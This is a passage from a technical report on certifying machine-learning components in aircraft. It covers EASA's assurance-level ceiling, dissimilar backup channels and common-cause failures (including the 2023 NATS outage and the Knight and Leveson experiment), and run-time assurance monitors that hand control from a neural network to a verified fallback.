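Issue 02 rules out that possibility for now. For supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, EASA will initially accept only AI components that contain no items at development assurance level (DAL) A or B. In air traffic systems, which use two other scales, it excludes software assurance levels (SWAL) 1 and 2 and assurance levels (AL) 1 to 3. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, EASA will accept only DAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5, because the methods of checking these models are less mature.

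Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA bases its special conditions and certification review items for AI projects on the Concept Paper. The ceiling can therefore apply to an applicant even though the Concept Paper is not binding.

The ceiling applies to everything inside the AI component, including the ordinary software that prepares the images and processes the network's output. A level A program that checks the network therefore has to be outside the component.

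EASA adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". If a level C component contains two networks that check each other, the applicant might argue under the ordinary standard that each needs only level D, but under EASA's text both stay at level C.

It is less clear whether the AI component as a whole may take a lower level because a conventional channel works beside it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the restriction broadly, writing that an applicant gets no reduction simply because the AI is one part of a larger system. If EASA applies it that way, an AI component in a catastrophic function stays at level A, and no parallel channel can bring it under the ceiling. The wording of Issue 02 supports a narrower reading. Under it, applicants are to carry the allocation down to the AI component and may not reduce levels for items within it,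 but different AI components in one system may have different levels. An applicant whose design depends on this point would be wise to have EASA settle it in a certification review item before building anything.

Level C is itself hard for a neural network to reach. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) argues that a system for reading airport signs can reach it with two dissimilar networks and a safety monitor that compares their outputs. The developers used different network designs, training software and data for the two networks, and worked through the level C objectives of DO-178C. The paper is the developers' own case study and does not report approval by an authority.

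### The runway camera, alone and paired

In fog, the camera function on its own needs level A, which is above the ceiling. Adding a second camera and a second computer running the same network would protect only against hardware failures. The shared network would still be the only member, so it would still need level A.

When engineers cannot fully trust a component, they usually pair it with something more trustworthy. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites Bloomfield and Rushby for the principle that the architecture should compensate for weak assurance, for example with a strongly assured guard or a second channel of a different kind. For a landing, the second channel could be an instrument landing system (ILS) receiver, which provides guidance from radio beams transmitted from the airport. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023)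 describes a similar layout, in which a camera is one source of landing guidance along with ILS and satellite navigation.

| Arrangement for landing in fog | Level of the AI | Level of the ILS channel | EASA's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | A | None | Over |
| Two cameras with the same network | A | None | Over |
| Camera as the strong member | A | C | Over |
| Equal members | B | B | Over |
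| ILS as the strong member | C | A | Within, if the AI component may take a lower level than the function |

Only the last arrangement is open to an applicant, and it has conditions. If the autopilot follows the camera while the ILS receiver waits as a spare, an unnoticed camera error can still put the aircraft beside the runway. The camera alone would then cause the failure, so the network would need level A despite the spare. The network can qualify for level C only if the design prevents the camera from misleading the autopilot by itself. Comparing the two channels can do this, provided that the comparing device is also at level A and outside the AI component.

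The ceiling is less restrictive for lesser hazards. If the worst result of wrong guidance were hazardous, the camera alone would need level B and would still be excluded. If it were paired with an independent conventional channel, both could be at level C. If the worst result were major, the camera could work alone at level C.

The applicant must calculate the probability of losing guidance and the probability of wrong guidance separately, since assurance levels do not determine either. Suppose that on a one-hour flight the camera channel has a 10⁻⁴ probability of losing its output and a 10⁻⁴ probability of giving a wrong position, and that the ILS channel has a 10⁻⁶ probability of each. The system compares the two channels and disconnects with a warning if they disagree or if either one stops.

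| | Limit per flight hour | Camera alone | Camera and ILS compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance that nobody notices (catastrophic) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ at most |
| Loss of guidance with a warning (major) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | About 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Unnoticed wrong guidance now requires both channels to be wrong together, which is well within the catastrophic limit if their errors are independent. But loss of guidance is about twice as likely as before, because every camera error that the comparison catches also disconnects the system, and it now exceeds the major limit by a factor of twenty. An analysis that combined loss and wrong guidance as "failure of the runway function" would hide this difference. The designer could add a third source, such as satellite navigation, so that when one channel drops out, the other two can continue if they agree.

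The developers of the runway sign reader faced the same trade-off. They set the monitor's limit on disagreement between the two networks so that the system would be available 95% of the time. A system that may withhold its answer 5% of the time is acceptable when a pilot can read the sign instead, but not for landing in fog.

### Does the ceiling keep out useful systems?

Applicants can object that the one permitted arrangement needs a conventional level A channel that can already guide the aircraft. At an airport with ILS, the camera can only supplement a system that works without it, yet a camera would be most useful at an airport without ILS, where there may be no level A channel to pair it with. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins, say that aviation is turning to machine learning for problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve,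 such as perception in poor visibility. An applicant with no conventional solution to such a problem would have no channel to pair with the AI.

The objection also concerns safety. EASA told the Asian and Pacific directors that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. If the ceiling excludes one of those applications, crews continue to face the existing danger. Issue 02 says the demanding standards already push some applicants towards proposing AI that works from explicit knowledge instead of learning from data.

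EASA gives two reasons for the limit in Issue 02. Operators have little experience with systems built under its guidance, and several of the hardest objectives at the highest levels have no accepted means of compliance. EASA promises to revisit the limit once there is more experience.

Service experience might eventually help to justify level B, but it cannot supply the missing evidence for level A. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. By the same arithmetic, a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each used an unchanged AI function for 3,000 hours a year without a failure would need a thousand years to support the figure for a catastrophic failure condition, ten years for a hazardous one and about five weeks for a major one. A landing aid would take much longer, because each flight uses it for only a few minutes.

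Conventional software reaches level A through its development process rather than flying hours. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that assurance for neural networks often depends mainly on results on test images, which may reveal little about situations the images do not cover. EASA's second reason is therefore the more serious obstacle at level A, and it would remain even if the first AI systems flew for years without trouble.

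The joint SAE and EUROCAE guidelines, ARP6983/ED-324, are meant to provide part of the missing method, but their publication has been delayed again. Workshop slides from ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the planned date.

The FAA's incremental approach starts with advisory functions at level D and does not make approval of a level A function any more certain.

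### Have the newer drafts moved the ceiling?

EASA's two newer drafts do not appear to remove the limit, although its exact level in them is less certain. NPA 2025-07 initially restricts how critical an AI function may be, which suggests some limit, but not necessarily the same one.

Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper may soften the ceiling's effect. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, EASA proposes to give credit for a "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, a dedicated EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step, but not below a set minimum and not for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The draft would also let companies run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data.

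The essay does not mention the ban on levels A and B. If the ban stays and EASA applies it after the reduction, a camera function whose worst failure is hazardous could drop from level B to level C and work without a conventional channel. That would meet much of the applicants' objection for hazardous functions. The camera that guides an autopilot to the runway in fog would not benefit, because its worst failure is catastrophic and it would still need the level A channel beside it.

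## Does a second AI system count as a backup?

A second AI system counts as a backup only against failures that it does not share with the first. Running a copy of a neural network on a second computer protects against computer failure but not against the network's own mistakes. A separately trained network will avoid some of those mistakes and repeat others, and no test of practical length can show that the repeated ones are rare enough to meet the requirement for catastrophic failure conditions. The most credible backup works on a different physical principle, as when a radio receiver is paired with a runway camera.

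### What sharing does to the arithmetic

Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10,000 uses. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same use is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million uses.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that makes both channels fail. The probability that this cause disables both channels is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, or once in a million uses. The other 99% of failures still coincide by chance about once in 100 million uses, which adds little to the total.

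| Share of failures that strike both channels | Probability that both fail on one use |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | About 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | About 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 10⁻⁴ |

Making each channel more reliable also helps less than one would expect. Halving each channel's failure rate cuts the rate of joint failures to a quarter if the channels fail independently, but only to half if most joint failures have shared causes and those causes still account for the same share of each channel's failures.

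The runway camera and instrument landing system (ILS) receiver described earlier gave wrong positions with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, so independent errors would coincide with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. To stay within the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures, the camera could share the cause of only about one in 1,100 of the receiver's errors. If it shared 1% of them, both would be wrong together with a probability of about 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

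### Looking for shared causes

Engineers cannot look up the shared fraction on a data sheet, so they search for shared causes one at a time. The standard ARP4761A calls this work common cause analysis and divides it into three parts. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the aircraft compartment by compartment and look for ways neighbouring equipment could interfere, such as a pipe that might leak onto two computers. In a particular risks analysis, they take one event at a time, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre, and trace everything it could damage. In a common mode analysis, they check each assumption in the safety assessment that two failures are independent.

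Keeping equipment apart is not enough to make software independent, because computers at opposite ends of an aircraft can still run the same faulty program. The definition of independence in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, an earlier edition of the guidance on 25.1309, is therefore too broad for software. It describes isolation as preventing the failure of one system from causing the failure of another, and adds that isolation "is also termed independence".

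Applied to two neural networks that both look for the runway, the search might produce a list like this:

| Shared element | How one cause could defeat both networks | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A supply fails and both computers stop | Separate supplies |
| Location | Heat in one equipment bay reaches both computers | Separate bays |
| Sensor | Dirt on one lens spoils the image for both | A second camera elsewhere on the aircraft |
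| Requirements | Nobody specified how to treat a closed runway | Separately written requirements |
| Training data | Neither network trained on snow-covered runways | Separate data, checked for the same gaps |
| Tools | A fault in one training library affects both models | Different tools |
| Inputs | Low sun washes out the runway edges in every camera image | A sensor that does not use visible light |

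Established methods deal well with the first three rows. Requirements are harder to separate, because both development teams must build the same function. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Bishop that identified ambiguities and omissions in specifications as important sources of shared faults. The last three rows matter most for machine learning, and an inspector cannot check them by physically examining the aircraft.

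### An identical backup: the UK failure of 28 August 2023

The UK flight-planning system that failed in 2023 ran ordinary software, but a pair of identical neural networks would have the same weakness. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) commissioned from an independent panel, describes what happened.

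NATS (En Route) plc, known as NERL, is the UK's main provider of air traffic services. Its primary and secondary systems for processing flight plans had separate power supplies and data feeds and were in separate equipment rooms, but both ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

At 08:32 on 28 August, a public holiday, the primary system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, had added extra waypoints (named positions along the route), as it normally does. NERL's software had to work out where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. After finding the entry point, it searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan, and rejected two candidates that did not. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan also contained DVL,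 but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

The primary system registered a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended, so that corrupt data could not reach controllers. The secondary system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason. Both systems were out of action about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

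Staff could process about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Restarting the system did not help because the message switch that fed it kept the unprocessed plan at the front of its queue and resent it after every reconnection. NERL's engineers did not bring in the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer worked out that the plan had to come out of the queue, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27. Flight restrictions had begun at 11:00, and from 13:00 the limit was 30 flights an hour for all UK airspace. The last restrictions ended at 18:03.

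The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Nobody reported a safety occurrence as a direct result. The shutdown stopped bad data from reaching controllers, but the backup did not keep the service running.

NERL and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the secondary system was mainly meant to cover hardware failures and failed connections. It was never a backup against a software mistake, and the software had already processed more than 15 million flight plans with no sign of one. NERL uses dissimilar software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It said the main obstacle to doing the same for other systems was the cost of development, integration and safety assurance.

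In June 2024, NERL found that the system's original 2018 software, which had slightly different logic, would have sent the problem plan for manual processing and continued with the rest. That version also lacked the logic to handle the duplicate code, but a separate check would have caught the nonsensical result. The check was lost when Frequentis Comsoft rewrote the software in 2021. NERL had not known the check existed, so it could not have relied on it in a safety argument.

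The panel concluded that the design should have been able to quarantine a plan that would otherwise stop the system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the secondary system should not have received data that had already stopped the primary. That remedy would be difficult to copy in a landing system because an aircraft on approach needs its position from the camera's current images, whereas a flight plan can wait.

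### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

An alternative to an identical backup is a second program written by another team. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other, and a voting device takes the majority answer. In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

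Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs for a simplified anti-missile system, and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote another eighteen. Each program determined from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

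Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the number expected if they had failed independently (about 126, which follows from the paper's test statistic). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than that average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, they would have been expected to coincide about 0.3 times. Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times but never on the same test as a Virginia program. Nobody could have identified the good and bad pairs from where the programmers had studied.

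About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line when a given point is the vertex of the angle. They made the same mistakes because they misunderstood the same piece of mathematics, not because they copied from each other.

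### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They objected that the programmers were students, the problem was small, no development method was prescribed and 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They also said that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced very few identical faults.

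In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. The students' programs failed in 0.07% of cases on average, much less often than the UCLA programs for which the critics had published failure rates. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, because programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input. They said none of the UCLA experiments had tested independence statistically.

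A later NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, supports them on this point. It used 20 programs from four universities. According to the reply, the study's research group, which included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

The critics had a better argument about what counts as a failure. One of them, Mark Joseph, wrote that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several programs make similar errors at the same time. If they make different errors, the voting device can detect the disagreement and withhold an answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on whether the aircraft can do without the function. On the Airbus A310, two dissimilar programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed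 too much for too long. Detecting an error was enough there because other procedures still allowed a safe landing, but a flight control system that must keep working cannot simply disconnect.

Voting among dissimilar programs did improve reliability in the experiment. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, roughly an eighteenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rates in the original paper would have given groups of three an average of about 0.000001. An engineer who multiplied the programs' failure rates would therefore have underestimated a group's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

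Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result would hold for every program, and larger projects with professional programmers might do better. But even a better laboratory result would not establish the failure rate required for a catastrophic failure condition. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. A pair would have to be tested for about three billion hours without a joint failure, which is as long as the test for a single program.

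### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their developers share nothing except the problem. Eckhardt and Lee explained this with a simple model. Let θ be the probability that a newly developed program fails on a particular input. This probability is low for easy inputs and higher for difficult ones. If two teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on an input chosen at random is the average of θ²:

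P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so on average the two programs fail together more often than this, even though the teams never communicated.

The low-sun example from earlier fits this model. The network errs in one image in 100, but only on the one approach in 100 where the sun is low. Suppose a second network has the same weakness but errs independently of the first on each image. On a low-sun approach, both are wrong in one image in 10,000. Because only one approach in 100 has low sun, both are wrong in one image in a million overall, a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all approaches. A 1% share of common failures would give the same overall rate.

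Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that work in different ways. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance, which measures how far the same inputs are difficult for both methods. The covariance can be zero or even negative, and a negative value means the pair does better than independence predicts. If the second channel has trouble on one approach in 100 for reasons unrelated to the sun, such as a disturbed radio beam, the joint rate falls back to one in 100 million. If the two kinds of trouble never occur on the same approach, it falls to zero. A developer should therefore choose a second channel that has difficulty with different inputs, even if its average error rate is no better.

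### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Several recent studies measure errors shared by AI models that write computer programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the actual improvement from voting divided by the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Suppose each program solves 90% of problems. Three programs that fail independently would solve 97.2% by majority vote, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. If the measured result is 93%, the gain is only 3 points and the effectiveness is about 42%.

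*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises several experiments of this kind. Ron and colleagues found that voting among three programs written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining different models made their failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. Tihanyi and colleagues found broadly the same coding errors in nine models from several companies.

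Having different suppliers is weak evidence that two AI systems will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that companies train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test on the same benchmarks. It also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Eckhardt and Lee's model offers a possible explanation. A more capable AI system makes fewer random errors, so a larger share of its remaining errors may come from cases that are hard for every system.

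These figures do not apply directly to a runway camera, because a code-writing model is far larger than the network in a camera system and learns from different material. The causes could still apply to vision systems, whose developers also reuse public image collections and often start from networks that others have trained.

For vision, researchers are still working out what to measure. Two detectors can both miss the runway or both put it in the wrong place, and if the positions they report differ slightly, someone has to decide whether they agree. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two new metrics for groups of detectors and reports that they can guide design choices. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), a more general study, describes itself as a starting point for further research. An applicant could use such metrics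 to compare pairs of detectors, but would still need to show that the test images include the conditions in which both are likely to fail.

The two networks in the airport sign reader described earlier have different designs, training software and data, so they differ more than most pairs. These differences at least partly address the training and tools rows of the common cause list. Both networks still use camera images, so glare or dirt on a sign could mislead both.

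### Which differences earn credit?

In certification, credit means that an applicant may rely on a feature in the safety assessment, either to reduce a calculated probability or to justify a lower development assurance level (DAL). A second channel could reasonably earn the following:

| Second channel | What it covers | Reasonable credit |
|---|---|---|
| Same model on a second computer | Random hardware failures | Hardware probabilities only |
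| Same design and data, trained again from a different random start | Hardware failures and some chance errors | As above; none for model errors |
| Different design, tools and data, but the same kind of sensor | Many model errors, though not images that are difficult for any camera | Detection of some errors, and support for an argument about independence |
| Different physical principle and conventional software | Most of the camera's errors, including those caused by poor images | Probabilities may be multiplied, with an allowance for any shared causes that remain |

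The third row is the most debatable. Ordinary assurance-level rules can allow a lower level for items developed independently, and a developer who has separated requirements, data and tools has made real progress towards that independence. But multiplying the two networks' error rates would assume that they tend to fail on different images, which the developer still has to demonstrate. EASA also does not allow a lower level for items inside an AI component, so putting two networks in one component would not reduce the level required for either.

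The fourth row also has conditions. A camera and an ILS receiver respond to different physical signals, but both may depend on the same power supply or comparing device. If the camera system takes the runway's position from a database and the receiver's guidance is checked against that database, one wrong entry could corrupt both the camera system's output and the check on the receiver. The same weather can also degrade different sensors, as heavy rain can with a camera and a laser scanner.

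Some functions have no conventional second channel. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider it infeasible at present to assure machine learning by understanding its internal workings, and prefer to surround it with diverse replacements and simpler guards. Because a guard often needs machine learning itself to perceive the surroundings, they would then add further, simpler layers until the system relies on conventionally engineered parts. They say that such architectures can deliver strong assurance with only weak assumptions about the AI, which holds if the last layer can keep the aircraft safe without correct output from any of the networks. If every layer depends on a camera image, the design still assumes that the networks will not all misread it, which is a strong assumption for a catastrophic failure condition.

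## How is a failing AI component detected and replaced in flight?

The usual method is run-time assurance. Engineers cannot verify the AI component, so a monitor that they can verify checks it during flight, and a switch passes control to a trusted fallback before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. This works best where a simple, independent measurement can detect the problem and the fallback is safe from wherever the aircraft is. Taxiing along a painted line nearly meets both conditions. They are much harder to meet when landing by camera at an airport without radio guidance.

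### From the network to the fallback and back

Suppose a small aircraft steers itself along a runway centreline before take-off. A run-time assurance system for it would work like this:

1. A neural network, the untrusted function, estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. Ordinary software steers by those estimates.
2. A trusted monitor measures the aircraft's position in another way, such as by satellite navigation, and checks whether the aircraft is heading for the runway edge.
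3. If it is, a switch disconnects the network from the steering.
4. The fallback takes over. In this case it simply brakes.
5. Once the aircraft is safe and the network's estimates agree with the monitor again, the system may return control to the network.

Safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so all three need the assurance level required for the whole function. At level A or B, they must be outside the AI component.

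If the system returned control to the network as soon as the alarm stopped, a network that was wrong every few seconds would make the aircraft switch repeatedly between two controllers. Designers can prevent this by making the conditions for returning control to the network stricter than those for taking it away, for example by requiring several seconds of agreement.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the untrusted function can also be a human. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning, takes over from a fighter pilot who is about to fly into the ground.

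### Simplex and ASTM F3269

According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), run-time assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha, a co-author of the paper, described in 2001. Simplex pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verified backup. The three computers in a triplex flight control system all do the same job equally well, but a Simplex backup may perform poorly as long as it is safe, which allows it to be simple enough to verify.

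The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a standard practice for drones, F3269-17, and revised it in 2021. The practice covers aircraft that contain a "complex function", such as a neural network. Under it, developers bound the aircraft's behaviour by monitoring that function. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) described an ambitious goal of having the FAA agree that monitors and architecture built to the standard were sufficient, so that a drone's developer could keep changing the complex function without recertifying the vehicle. The standard is not binding unless an authority accepts it as a means of compliance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* nevertheless calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying neural network controllers.

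### How early must the monitor act?

The system has to finish its work before the aircraft reaches the limit:

detection time + switching time + recovery time < time left before the limit

More generally, Bansal and colleagues require a set of situations in which the fallback always has a safe action available, and each such action must lead to another situation in the same set. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the aircraft is still inside that set.

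In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), a Cessna 208B taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. Its sideways speed is its taxi speed multiplied by the sine of its heading error, so if it points 10 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second.

The remaining figures are hypothetical. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and the monitor's position may be wrong by 1 metre. Detection takes 1 second and switching 0.2 seconds, during which the aircraft drifts 1.0 metre sideways. The brakes then slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it rolls another 12.5 metres before it stops and moves a further 2.2 metres sideways. The monitor must therefore act by the time it measures an offset of 8 − 1 − 1.0 − 2.2 = 3.8 metres.

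| Situation | Drift before braking starts | Drift while braking | Latest offset at which the monitor can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, 10 degrees off | 1.0 m | 2.2 m | 3.8 m |
| 5 m/s, 20 degrees off | 2.1 m | 4.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 5 m/s, 10 degrees off, with the network still turning the nosewheel 5 degrees the wrong way | 1.4 m | 3.4 m | 2.2 m |
| 2.5 m/s, 10 degrees off | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 5.9 m |

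A monitor that always waited for 3.8 metres would act too late if the aircraft pointed 20 degrees off or was still turning. A better monitor would continuously calculate where the aircraft would stop if the brakes came on now, allowing for the worst steering command the network could give in the meantime. The table also shows that halving the speed cuts the drift after detection begins by two thirds, because the braking distance falls to a quarter.

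Detection time is partly a design choice. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in 10,000. In an hour it would make 36,000 checks and stop the aircraft needlessly three or four times. Requiring three alarms in a row would add only 0.2 seconds to detection and would remove nearly all the false alarms if they were independent. But glare or a weak satellite signal can last several seconds and trigger a run of alarms. Waiting long enough to outlast them could use up the margin needed to respond to a real failure.

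### What should the monitor watch?

Cofer lists four places where a monitor can look for trouble.

| What the monitor watches | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An image unlike those the network trained on | Errors on ordinary images |
| The network's internal state | Activation patterns that have gone with poor results or low confidence | Errors made with high confidence |
| Outputs | A position outside the possible range, or two outputs that conflict | Wrong values that look plausible |
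| The aircraft's behaviour | Position on the runway, or the limits of the flight envelope | Errors that have not yet moved the aircraft |

An input monitor is the most direct way to detect when the aircraft has left the operational design domain (ODD). EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 distinguishes the AI component's ODD from the separate operational domain of the larger system around it. Data can fall outside either domain because a sensor fails or reaches its limits, or because operations change.

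EASA expects applicants to need some combination of three measures: monitoring that detects when data fall outside the AI component's operational design domain (ODD), a function that keeps delivering the intended behaviour when they do, and a function that keeps the aircraft safe when the data are also outside the system's domain. For a landing system with a camera and an ILS receiver, fog might lie outside the camera network's ODD but inside the system's domain, so the system would have to keep guiding the aircraft by ILS. If conditions also exceeded the system's domain, guidance could not continue, and EASA would expect an alert and a procedure for the crew.

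Checking the boundary is fairly simple when the inputs are a few numbers, such as speed and altitude. It is much harder for images, because nobody can write down the limits of a normal runway picture as a list of values. EASA suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, a program that checks whether an image resembles the training data. Such a program is often a trained model too, and then needs its own assurance. An image can also resemble the training data and still be one that the network gets wrong. If low sun is within the ODD, as it could be for the camera described earlier, an input monitor may pass the images that cause the network's errors.

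Confidence monitors have a similar weakness, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. EASA notes that AI components may be able to estimate the uncertainty of their outputs and feed it to a monitor, but Bansal and colleagues observe that such estimates give no deterministic guarantee of safety.

Checking that outputs are within range is easy but catches few errors. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) examines TaxiNet, a taxiing network whose developers had scaled its outputs to stay within the safe range, yet the aircraft could still end up in an unsafe position. If a network outputs "one metre left" when the aircraft is three metres right, the output is wrong but still passes the range check.

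Monitoring the aircraft's behaviour avoids these problems because it does not require identifying why the network is wrong. However, a behaviour monitor acts only after the error has begun to move the aircraft. A sensible design uses input and confidence monitors for early warning and relies on a behaviour monitor for the safety guarantee.

### A taxiing aircraft with four monitors

Cofer and his colleagues at Collins Aerospace built such a combination for a problem set by Boeing, under a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their 2020 demonstration used a network that estimated the centreline's position from camera images. The system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily.

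The preferred monitor estimated the distance from the centreline by adding up satellite velocity measurements. If the satellite signal was missing or less accurate, the system used a conventional vision program that looked for the edges of the painted line. If neither was available, it used an inertial monitor, which added up accelerations starting from the best previous estimate. A confidence monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data.

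The inertial monitor is useful only for a short time because small errors accumulate. For instance, a constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 10 metres after 20, which is more than the 8-metre limit in the taxiing example.

A selector picked the monitor with the best estimate, and a contingency manager chose between three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The confidence monitor helped determine when the aircraft could recover from a temporary slowdown or stop. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software matched them.

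To provoke failures, the team trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and then tested by taxiing at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but does not say how many runs there were, how many failures the monitors missed or how often they stopped the aircraft needlessly. The demonstration shows that the architecture can work against a large, deliberate weakness in the network, but it does not provide a failure rate for a safety assessment.

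Cofer and others later published a flight test of a collision avoidance network with run-time assurance, cited in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In continuing research on centreline tracking, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* combines run-time monitoring with an analysis of how well the network and the whole system perform, and relates the work to EASA's assurance objectives.

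### Handing over without a jolt

A switch that is fast enough can still do harm if it makes the aeroplane lurch. If the camera places the runway centreline 6 metres from where the ILS receiver does, the autopilot receives a sudden 6-metre error when the switch happens and may bank sharply close to the ground to correct it.

Paragraph 25.1329 of both the American and European rules, which covers autopilots and other flight guidance systems, limits such disturbances. Engaging the system, or switching a mode or sensor, may cause no more than a minor transient. The same limit applies when automatic control disengages in normal conditions. In rare or non-normal conditions, disengagement may cause at most a significant transient.

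The American text defines these terms mainly by their effects. A minor transient does not significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can deal with it easily. A significant transient may cause a significant loss of margin and even non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not demand exceptional skill or strength from the pilot. Replacing the camera with the ILS receiver counts as switching a sensor, so it has to be gentler than an automatic disconnection after a failure is allowed to be. (The pilot's own means of disconnecting the autopilot come under the same paragraph.)

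Engineers can smooth the switch from the network to the fallback. They can run the fallback continuously in the background and keep its calculations matched to the aircraft's current state, so that its first command is close to the network's last one. They can also phase in any remaining difference over a few seconds, or limit how fast the controls may move.

A smooth handover takes time, however. If the system blends evenly from the network's command to the fallback's over 4 seconds, the network has half its influence on average, which is roughly equivalent to leaving it in full control for another 2 seconds. It is safer to disconnect the network at once, start the fallback from the network's last command and gradually remove the difference between that command and the fallback's own. The aircraft still partly follows a bad command during this fade, so the designer has to include the fade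 in the recovery time.

Issue 02 also expects the system to identify the failure for the crew, explain its effect on the output and, where applicable, offer a backup or another way to do the task. Even with this information, a pilot may not be able to react in time.

### Finding the network's mistakes before take-off
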